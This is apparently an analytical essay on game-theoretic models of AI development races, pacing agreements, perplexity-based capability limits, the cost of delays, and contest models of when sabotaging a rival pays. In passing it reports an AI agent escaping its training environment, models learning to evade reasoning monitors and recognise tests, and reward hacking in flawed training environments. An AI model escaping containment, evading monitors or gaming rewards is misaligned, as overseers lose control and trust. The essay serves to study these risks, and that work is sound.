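It seems obvious that a large enough disaster would deter anyone from racing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes conditions in which it wouldn't. Two players are close to deploying AGI. The one that deploys, called the leader, pays a cost $I$. With probability $\pi$ the system is safe and produces a value $V$, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share $S$. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each of them $D$. Their expected payoffs are:

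- Leader: $(1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$
- Follower: $S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

For deployment to have a positive expected value, however, $V$ must exceed

$$\frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}.$$

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region. With $S = 0$, $\pi = 0.8$, $I = 10$ and $D = 200$, it runs from 12.5 to 62.5. If the system is worth 40, a player can expect $-18$ from deploying and $-40$ from letting its rival deploy, so it deploys. Doubling $D$ raises the top of the region to 112.5 but leaves the bottom unchanged, so a worse disaster lowers the expected payoff from deploying without making deployment less likely.

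Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that waits keeps the peace, so fear of war discourages a first strike. In his model, a player that waits gets no such protection, because its rival deploys instead. The comparison omits the possibility that neither deploys. Tan defends this omission by saying that he is describing a race already under way. He cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first, but he says they model the choice players face before a race starts. The suicide region is therefore relevant only to a developer that is nearly certain its rival will deploy.

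The result also requires the rival's system to be exactly as safe as the developer's own. When Tan lets the two differ, with $S = 0$, the advantage of leading becomes

$$\pi_{\text{self}}V - I + D(\pi_{\text{self}} - \pi_{\text{rival}}).$$

He calls the last term the saviour premium. If $D = 200$, a developer that thinks its own system is 80% safe and its rival's 70% safe would deploy even a worthless system, because it expects $-50$ from leading and $-60$ from following. Leaders of several AI companies have justified their haste by saying they are more careful than their rivals, and the formula shows how such a belief could push the most worried developers to move first.

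But the formula also implies that fear of disaster restrains a developer that expects delay to make the outcome safer, which weakens Tan's main claim. Elsewhere in the model, more time for safety research makes a system safer. Suppose that waiting means the rival deploys later, with a system that is 90% safe. For a system worth 40, leading is then better than waiting by 2 when $D = 200$, but worse by 18 when $D = 400$.

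Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that people survive, would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. But such a disaster might lower both sides' estimates of $\pi$. If $\pi$ fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the bottom of the suicide region would double to 25, because a less safe system is less likely to deliver the prize. The top would rise to 325, leaving a wide range in which reckless deployment could still happen.

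### When fear leads to a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about two states that must each decide whether to pause work on superintelligence. In its model, a state gets 1 if it wins safely, $1-W$ if its rival wins safely and $-C$ if there is a disaster. The winner causes a disaster with probability 15% if it raced, and never if it paused.

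If both states make the same choice, a state that is ahead by $\Delta$ wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$, where $\sigma$ measures technological uncertainty and $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity. Racing while the rival pauses counts as an extra 0.15 of lead. With $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the paper's formulas give the following stable outcomes.

| Stable outcome | States level | One state 0.2 ahead |
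|---|---|---|
| Both race | $C$ below 1.59 | $C$ below 1.35 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Either both race or both pause | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never |
| Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 3.56 |

A lead can make it easier or harder for both states to pause. At $C = 2$, two evenly matched states could both pause if they trusted each other. If one is 0.2 ahead, it pauses, but the other races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. At $C = 5$, evenly matched states still need trust, but when one has a clear lead, the only stable outcome is for both to pause.

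Pausing also becomes easier when losing is less bad or luck matters more. For level states, lowering $W$ to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds from 1.59 to 0.81 and from 8.86 to 5.9. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.2 instead of lowering $W$ reduces them to 0.76 and 2.16.

Fear restrains states here because a state that pauses and wins removes the danger. In Tan's main case, by contrast, a player that holds back does not change the chance of disaster. To judge whether fear will restrain a developer, an assessor should therefore ask whether the developer believes its own restraint would make the outcome safer.

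The moratorium model probably makes pausing look too attractive. In the model, when both states pause, one still wins, and with a perfectly safe system. Neither state would win under a lasting moratorium, so the model's "pause" is closer to slow and careful development.

The 15% risk is also a judgement, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% put the chance of very bad outcomes at 10% or more. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. If racing carried a 5% risk and gave a correspondingly smaller boost, evenly matched states could both pause once $C$ exceeded 2.93, and would certainly do so above 5.16.

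They argue that governments' perception of $C$ is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. These show concern, but they are weak evidence of how much advantage a government would give up.

### Choosing a speed at every moment

In both of these models, each side decides once. In Fudenberg and Koh's game of racing and pacing, firms can keep adjusting their speed, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for, and it rises at a constant speed $g$, where $g$ is between 0 and 1.

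Once the leader is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard rate, the probability of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. For example, a constant hazard rate of 0.9 means about a 0.9% chance of disaster in the next hundredth of a unit of time and a 59% chance over a whole unit. The rate may rise as the leader gets further above the threshold. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up.

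The hazard can change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it with an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate at which racing forever from the threshold would be worth the same as under the actual hazard. If the actual hazard rate is constant, the effective hazard equals it.

A firm's profit grows at a rate of $\alpha$ times its own speed minus $\beta$ times its rival's. Let $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$. The effective hazard, $h$, reduces the value of future profits just as slower growth would.

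- If both firms race, profit grows at $2 - 1 = 1$, or $1 - h$ after allowing for the hazard.
- If both pace along the threshold, profit grows at $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, with no hazard.
- If the leader paces while its rival races to catch up, the leader's profit grows at $1 - 1 = 0$, with no hazard until the rival overtakes.

Below $h = 0.5$, racing together is better than pacing together because $1 - h$ is above 0.5, so only racing is an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria. Above $h = 1$, a leader gains by pacing for a while even against a rival that always races, so only pacing is an equilibrium. In general, these cutoffs are $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$. The range between them is $(1-g)\beta$ wide, so trust matters more when a rival's progress does more damage to a firm's profits.

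### What slowing down alone costs

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, near the top of the middle range. The leader is on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader races immediately, its expected future profits are worth 0.3448 times its current rate of profit. If it paces until the rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, they are worth only 0.3396 times that rate, because the leader has lost its lead and avoided danger only for a short time.

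If the rival joins in pacing once it has caught up, the model's formulas give the leader a payoff of 0.370. Slowing down therefore lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5% if the rival doesn't respond and raises it by about 7% if the rival does. A leader choosing between racing forever and pacing until the rival catches up should pace if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to join. The exact threshold depends on the chosen parameters, which include a very high discount rate, but it shows that a leader may need only modest trust in its rival to slow down.

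The rival doesn't have to slow down while it is behind, so the arrangement favours a firm that is behind and disadvantages one with a big lead. In this example, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead does better by racing forever than by waiting for its rival, even if the rival is certain to pace afterwards. A longer lead led to more caution in the one-shot race model, but here it can make the leader less willing to slow down.

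Whether a firm slows down also depends on how far it starts from safety. A firm slightly above the threshold may pause until safety catches up, but one far above it races forever, because a long pause would mean giving up too much growth while still being exposed to the hazard.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. With a constant hazard, raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, so a hazard of 0.9 would rule out permanent racing. Patience also helps sustain pacing when the hazard rises with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

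Some of the model's simplifications make restraint look harder than it is. For instance, the firms care only about their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also counted harm to society. A more worrying assumption is that both firms know where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross. If two developers disagreed about this, each could think it was pacing but look to the other as if it were racing.

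### Hidden models and slow detection

Unreleased models make it more tempting to cheat on pacing, and the temptation grows the longer they stay hidden. Suppose a new capability becomes visible, and affects profits and danger, only after a lag $L$. A firm that races in secret then gains a lead of $(1-g)L$.

With the same parameters and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.382 when the lag is 0.3 and 0.410 when the lag is 1, so firms can sustain pacing at the shorter lag but not the longer one. The break-even lag is about 0.61. The lag matters only when the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, firms can't sustain pacing at any lag, and at 1 or above they can sustain it at every lag.

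The model probably understates the temptation, because it assumes developers earn nothing from hidden AI models until they release them. But OpenAI's coding team was benefiting from Astra months before outsiders could use it. This version of the model also ignores the harm that hidden AI models can cause inside a company.

Slow detection is even more harmful if a firm that stops can't start again, as in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*. In their main example, stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current rate of profit, while racing until disaster is worth only 1.18 times. Yet racing forever is an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 units of time on average to discover that its rival has stopped. A firm that stopped alone would fall behind and remain in danger for too long before its rival also stopped.

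They then let each firm suspect that its rival is "crazy" and will never stop. If detection takes 2 units of time on average, their formulas give three ranges of trust:

- When each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, both race until disaster.
- Between about 9% and 17%, they may either stop at once or race forever.
- Above about 17%, two rational firms become increasingly unlikely to race forever as trust grows.

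Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can make an agreement to stop harder to sustain. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time, the firms can still agree to stop at the same moment. If it takes a little less, the agreement collapses because each firm prefers to keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped. Stopping first in the hope that the rival will follow is worthwhile only if detection takes less than about 0.56 units.

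Tan raises a related problem with monitoring. A leader that can see its rival is far behind has time to be careful, but a developer that is behind and sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to deploy first.

### Warnings that rivals distrust

A developer that discovers a danger might try to slow the race by telling its rivals. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines why this may fail. In the model, two labs each have a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other.

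In the model, the labs fear losing their place in the race, so they demand so much evidence of danger before acting that even a compelling warning doesn't lead them to act together. The abstract calls this a hysteresis trap. Sharing evidence selectively makes the problem worse. If a lab discloses only evidence that makes a danger look severe, its rival has reason to suspect exaggeration and discount what it hears.

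A developer's warning is most credible to a rival that is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A developer with a long lead may be the first to see a danger but have trouble convincing its rivals, because they have no comparable model on which to repeat the test.

A rival can also fully believe a warning and still speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can publish proof of a dangerous capability. The proof helps others prepare defences, but it also suggests that the lab has made progress worth chasing, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. Advanced labs have more to lose from a chase, so they stay silent more often.

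Suppose that 60% of dangerous findings come from advanced labs, and that a rival speeds up after a warning only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the warning came from an advanced lab. A lab gains 2 from issuing a warning, minus a reporting burden that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. In equilibrium, advanced labs report 10% of their findings, less advanced labs report 15%, and the rival speeds up after half of the warnings.

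Rewarding labs for reporting would produce more warnings, but rivals would also speed up in response more often. If the value of a warning rises from 2 to 3, the reporting rates rise to 15% and 22.5%, and the rival speeds up after 75% of warnings. Even so, Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident on balance when preventing one is the lab's only reason to report, because the lab would not report if the rival's speeding up did more harm than the defences did good.

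Ding's main example involves both suspicion and rivalry. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme of restricted access for cybersecurity work. Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release plans. The evidence is clearer that progress by others can prompt a response. OpenAI has said that it began work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

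### Three or more developers

Nearly all of these results assume two players, but at least three companies are close to the front in 2026. Tan argues that his result extends to any number of players, because the shared harm from a disaster cancels out when comparing any two players' payoffs. Extra rivals may strengthen the result, since a developer that waits can be more confident that somebody else will deploy. Roussel and colleagues leave larger races to future work, but expect that a pause would be harder with more players.

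Fudenberg and Koh offer a more encouraging argument in *Racing to Ruin*. Suppose every firm sees immediately when another stops. Once the danger is great enough, the last firm still racing would prefer to stop. The second-to-last knows this, so it can stop and expect the last to follow, and the same reasoning works back through any number of firms. However, they make this argument only for firms that detect a stop immediately and trust one another to be rational, and real developers do neither.

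More rivals also mean more chances for restraint to fail. In the two-firm example, the leader needed a 17% chance that its rival would join. With four rivals who all had to join, and the same payoffs, it would need a 64% chance that each would join, assuming they decided independently. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the payoffs would change and firms would influence one another.

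Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model many firms, but those firms don't respond to one another's later moves. None of these papers works out what happens when two leaders are pacing and a third developer catches up and keeps racing. A developer deciding today whether to slow down would need to know whether the leaders would keep pacing and let the third pass, or both start racing again.

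## Measuring the push for predictive power and continuous operation

Two developers can pace each other only if they agree on what they are limiting. The race models treat capability as a single number that everyone can observe, but real AI systems have no such number. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested measuring capability by a model's predictive power, or how accurately it predicts unseen data.

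### What perplexity measures

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A tester scores the model by looking up the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. In an example from *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), the tester gives the model the words "I really like" from the sentence "I really like chocolate" and checks the probability it assigned to "chocolate".

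If the text has $N$ tokens and the model gave probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th one, its log loss $H$ and its perplexity are

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{H}.$$

A model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/10 has a log loss of about 2.30 and a perplexity of 10, and lower is better on both measures. Its uncertainty is the same as that of a random choice among ten equally likely words. Perplexity uses the geometric average of the probabilities, so a model that gives one correct word a probability of 1/5 and the next 1/20 also has a perplexity of 10.

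*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the log losses of the company's models on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Between these two points, the average probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further large gains in ability at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the average would be about 50%.

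### Why better prediction usually brings wider ability

Text records the results of many skills. A model predicts the next line of a program better if it can work out what the program does, and the last step of a proof better if it can follow the argument. Training a model to predict text therefore improves many abilities without developers having to choose them. Pachocki argues that most other techniques in AI development harness intelligence that comes from this training.

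Data from open-weight models support the link. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 such models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Log loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's composite measure. Release date accounts for part of that 90%, so log loss alone explains less.

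A lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Suppose two models answer the same two yes-or-no questions. The first gives each correct answer a probability of 0.6, so it gets both right, with a perplexity of 1.67. The second gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.45. It gets one wrong, but its perplexity is only 1.50 because it is so confident about the other.

Perplexity also measures only the effect of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results such as a solved problem or a working program. This can greatly improve how well a model uses its knowledge while barely changing how well the underlying model predicts text.

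### A careful developer's short advantage

A strong predictor could help with safety research, for example by predicting what an excellent researcher would write about a problem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, examines how to do this safely. One danger is that the model predicts a future in which a hostile superintelligence is writing the text, and then imitates it. Careful users would avoid questions that make such a prediction likely.

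Even if the leading developer uses its predictive model carefully, its rivals might not. Hubinger and colleagues expect other developers to copy the leader's training method, because it has been shown to work and a different one would be expensive to try. Other teams will therefore soon have equally strong predictors. But asking a trained model a different question takes little effort, so some teams may use theirs carelessly. By the time a model can predict a full solution to the safety problem, there may be hardly any time left to use that solution.

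If the leader asks too little of its model, a careless rival may cause a disaster first, but more ambitious questions are more likely to produce dangerous predictions. Hubinger and colleagues recommend using each generation of models for safety research as it arrives, instead of waiting for one that can do everything.

Developers' short leads in 2026 make this argument look strong. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer can restrict how customers use a model on its own servers, but not how they use a rival's model, and nobody controls an open-weight model after release. The argument is weaker if careful work can produce something useful within those few months and other developers adopt it.

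### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a series of "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until people had made a specific advance in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such an advance is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects those monitors to become less reliable as models improve, and models to get better at recognising tests.

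OpenAI's own figures help to explain the urgency. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the log losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one.

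The acceleration might be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about it, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Newer models may also train on more code, which would inflate their results on a test made of code. Ivanov found that it made little difference whether he tested open models on code, web pages or other text, but he had no access to OpenAI's models.

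Eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed people, and those limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

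Even publishing the scores gave OpenAI's rivals an advantage by showing them where it stood. Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later, so in this case disclosure by one developer did lead to disclosure by another. But a developer sacrifices much less by publishing a loss curve than by giving up its lead.

### Kaplan's reply

The Anthropic curve came with an essay by the company's chief science officer, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and called loss a far better guide to capability than the amount of computing used in training, but he gave three objections to basing a limit on loss.

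First, loss misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan compared the log losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Log loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning. The wider record is also consistent with Kaplan's view. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's log loss was still falling slowly.

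His second objection is that the measure is easy to game. Under a limit, a developer has a reason to make its model look weak, unlike in an ordinary benchmark contest. It could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

Even honest perplexity scores are hard to compare, because models split text into tokens differently. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in ten. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 10. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each the same probability, that probability is about 0.32, and its perplexity per token is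 about 3.2. Scoring every model on the same text, per character instead of per token, would solve this problem, but it would not stop anyone from gaming the test.

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining would lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path." A model trained this way can learn to get rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, adds that Anthropic has evidence linking some recent incidents to flawed reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which models practise.

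### Where the effort goes under a limit

A limit on one source of progress makes the others more attractive. Suppose a developer has 10 units of computing power to divide between pretraining, $x$, and reinforcement learning, $y$, and that its capability rises by

$$6\sqrt{x} + 4\sqrt{y}.$$

In this invented example, pretraining is more productive than reinforcement learning, and both have diminishing returns. Without a limit, the developer does best with $x = 6.9$ and $y = 3.1$, for a gain of 22.8. Capping $x$ at 2 would reduce the gain by 32% if the developer left $y$ unchanged. Instead, the developer moves all 4.9 spare units to reinforcement learning, so the gain falls by only 13% and spending on reinforcement learning rises to 2.6 times its previous level. If that work is more dangerous per unit, the limit could slow the race slightly but make it considerably riskier.

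Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among his open models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open reasoning models. A cap would therefore slow progress by about half at most (range 25% to 65%). He is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models, and developers under a cap would work harder on everything else. Kaplan's figures suggest a smaller effect. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points, more than the 16.6 points that Epoch AI estimates the best models gain in a year, although the two indexes aren't identical.

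Halving the speed of progress could still be worthwhile. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers might also spend the time looking for better training methods, in which case progress could jump when the limit rose.

Kaplan suggests tracking the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitors and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and having evaluators inside the companies check the figures. Developers would find it harder to game several measures at once than to game one, but they could still, for instance, run more copies of a permitted model or keep the same number running for more of the day.

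### Where idle time comes from

Some idle time has technical causes. If a cluster has 100,000 chips and each fails once in ten years on average, about 27 fail every day. Thousands of chips must work in sync during a large training run, so one failure can hold up the rest until engineers restart the run from a saved copy. Electricity shortages can keep functioning chips switched off, and software faults or slow connections can leave them waiting for data.

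Other delays are deliberate. A developer may hold a model back while evaluators test it or managers decide whether to approve it. It may also pause training, as OpenAI did with its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment.

A developer can delay a model without leaving its hardware idle. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The delay applies only to that training run, not to all the company's research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers or run safety experiments in the meantime.

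Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research on future models, though all the company's chips may still be busy during that time. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for all leading developers. Such a rule targets the advantage a developer gets from unreleased models, which a limit on pretraining would not address.

### What waiting costs

**Illustration 1: an idle cluster.** A developer buys a cluster for $20 billion and writes off the cost evenly over five years. Each day accounts for

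$$\frac{\$20\text{ billion}}{5 \times 365} \approx \$11\text{ million}.$$

A complete 30-day shutdown would waste about $330 million of the cluster's useful life. A power shortage that switched off a tenth of the cluster would cost $1.1 million a day.

Stopping the cluster loses the developer the work it would have done, but doesn't add $11 million to its bills, because that money is already spent. If the purchase was worthwhile, that work should be worth at least $11 million on an average day, and it could be worth far more in a close race. Chips also lose value as better ones arrive, so the developer can't make up for a lost month by running the cluster for an extra month at the end.

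The money invested in AI developers puts pressure on them to keep working. Quartz reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. Investors who pay that price expect rapid growth.

**Illustration 2: a test during a race.** A developer that is 90 days ahead of its rival loses a third of its lead if it stops for a 30-day test while the rival keeps going. If AI then doubles the speed of development, a developer that stops for the same test forgoes 60 days of progress at the old speed.

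The share of the lead that the test uses up depends on whether the developer measures its lead in time or in capability. If it is still 90 days ahead at the new speed, the test again uses up a third of the lead. But if its capability advantage stays the same while the rival also becomes twice as fast, the rival can close the gap in 45 days, and the test uses up two-thirds of the lead.

Anthropic's six-week delay would use up almost half of the same 90-day lead, and its 14-day wait at most about a sixth. The wait that Amodei proposes would use up between two-thirds and all of it if only one company observed it, which helps explain why he wants it to be law. In June, Anthropic argued against a single company pausing because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", as quoted by Quartz. In November, it made a small exception to that reasoning by delaying without waiting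 for its rivals to do the same.

### How much faster research has become

How much a developer loses by waiting depends on how much AI has sped up development. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. That is close to the doubling in the illustration.

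OpenAI's loss curve suggests a bigger change in pretraining. At the recent rate, six weeks of pretraining progress lowers log loss by about 0.018, which would have taken almost ten months at the earlier rate. Better hardware and larger models may account for some of the speedup, so it doesn't measure AI's contribution.

Gains on individual tasks can overstate the gain in overall AI progress. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, according to Quartz. In a company survey, the median employee estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. But *My picture of the present in AI*, an analysis from earlier in the year, estimated that engineering had become 1.6 times as fast and overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Engineering is only part of research, which also needs computing power for experiments, and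 progress also comes from larger training runs and better data. If a fifth of the work becomes four times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes only 1.18 times as fast.

METR's later, higher estimate suggests that AI has since spread to more of the work, although the two studies measured different things. Pachocki expects the acceleration to continue. In an interview quoted in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said AI might produce a series of pretraining advances within months, even without automating all of development.

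There is less evidence on whether developers respond by testing less. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. Competition is a plausible reason, but automated tests are also faster than manual ones, so shorter testing isn't necessarily worse. But some dangers take time to find however quickly the tests run, because people have to notice something odd and work out the cause.

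### When testing pays for itself

Testing a product before release may save more revenue than the delay loses. Suppose a product would bring in the same revenue every day, and a serious fault would force its developer to withdraw it for a year. A 30-day test then saves more than it loses if it lowers the chance of a withdrawal by more than 30/365, or about 8 percentage points. The threshold is higher in a race because customers may move to a rival during the test, though a rival would also gain from a withdrawal.

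Accidents cause idle time too. Altman and Brockman said OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". If stronger containment would have prevented the escape, avoiding the pause would have made up for some of the time spent building that containment.

A developer can also use a delay to improve safety and security. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to this work during its delay and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Better security may even protect the company's lead by making its models harder to steal.

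Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to Reuters figures cited in Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the shares had fallen the week before, but it doesn't suggest that investors always mark down a company's shares for slowing down.

Developers can't use all their hardware all the time, because they need spare chips to replace those that fail and some free capacity for sudden demand from customers. If the $20 billion cluster is busy 95% of the time, the remaining 5% is worth about $550,000 a day. Safety tests that can stop and restart at short notice could use some of that capacity without delaying other work.

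## Working out when sabotage pays

Once a developer has cut its own idle time as far as it can, it may still improve its position by sabotaging a rival. Economists have studied when sabotage benefits the saboteur in office promotions, lobbying and sport, and much of their reasoning requires only simple arithmetic.

### What counts as sabotage

A contest is a competition in which participants try to win a prize by spending resources they can't recover. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) defines sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning. Edward Lazear's 1989 paper on workers competing for promotion was one of the first to model sabotage. It defined sabotage more narrowly, as a costly action by one worker that reduces another's output.

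Sabotage can work through persuasion alone. In the 1890s the National Cash Register Company sent salesmen to follow its competitors' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders. Chowdhury and Gürtler also count advertisements that attack a rival's product as sabotage, though these are usually legal.

Sabotage differs from three other kinds of behaviour that are common in contests:

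- **Cheating** dishonestly improves the cheat's own result. A developer that trains its model on the answers to a benchmark is cheating.
- **Punishment** responds to a broken rule, often with no material benefit for the punisher. A government that fines a developer for ignoring a safety law is punishing it.
- **Risk-taking** doesn't need a victim. A developer that skips a safety test may endanger everyone, but it isn't trying to set a particular rival back.

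One act can belong to more than one category. A boxer who puts an irritant on his gloves to hurt his opponent's eyes is both cheating and sabotaging him. Someone who makes the rules can also disguise sabotage as punishment. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of Burma's military rulers, who kept Aung San Suu Kyi under house arrest when her party won 59% of the vote.

### The saboteur's payoff

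Suppose that winning is worth $w_1$ to a contestant and losing is worth $w_2$. Contestant $i$ chooses an effort $x_i$, which improves its own performance, and separately an amount of sabotage $z_{ij}$ against each rival $j$. In the standard model, its expected payoff is

$$w_2 + p_i(x,z)\,(w_1-w_2) - c_i(x_i,z_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is its chance of winning, which depends on everyone's effort and sabotage, and $c_i$ is the cost of its own effort and sabotage, including the cost of hiding the sabotage and the expected penalty if somebody finds out.

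The contestant should increase its sabotage against $j$ until a little more would cost as much as it gains:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_{ij}}\,(w_1-w_2) = \frac{\partial c_i}{\partial z_{ij}}.$$

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the prize spread, which is the difference between the winner's prize and the loser's. If even a small first act of sabotage costs more than it gains, the contestant should leave that rival alone. The same rule applies to effort, so a developer has to compare the gain from spending money on its own models with the gain from spending it on damaging a rival's.

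### Why sabotage pays less in a crowd

In a simple kind of contest, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. Suppose that $n$ contestants each put in one unit, so each has a chance of $1/n$. If one of them halves a rival's effort, total effort falls to $n - \tfrac12$ and the saboteur's chance rises by

$$\frac{1}{n-\frac12} - \frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{n(2n-1)}.$$

| Contestants | Chance at the start | Gain from halving one rival's effort | Gain from doubling one's own effort |
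|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 16.7 points | 16.7 points |
| 3 | 33.3% | 6.7 points | 16.7 points |
| 5 | 20% | 2.2 points | 13.3 points |

Damaging a rival helps a contestant as much as doubling its own effort when there are two contestants, but only a sixth as much when there are five. If winning is worth $1 billion more than losing and the attack costs $50 million, sabotage pays with two or three contestants but not with five, because the saboteur's gain would be only $22 million.

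The gain shrinks because the saboteur shares it with the rivals it left alone. With five contestants, the victim's chance falls from 20% to 11.1%. The saboteur gets 2.2 of the 8.9 points lost, and so does each of the other three rivals, although they contributed nothing and took no risk. Each contestant would therefore prefer somebody else to do the sabotage. For this reason, *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000), a study of lobbying, calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon.

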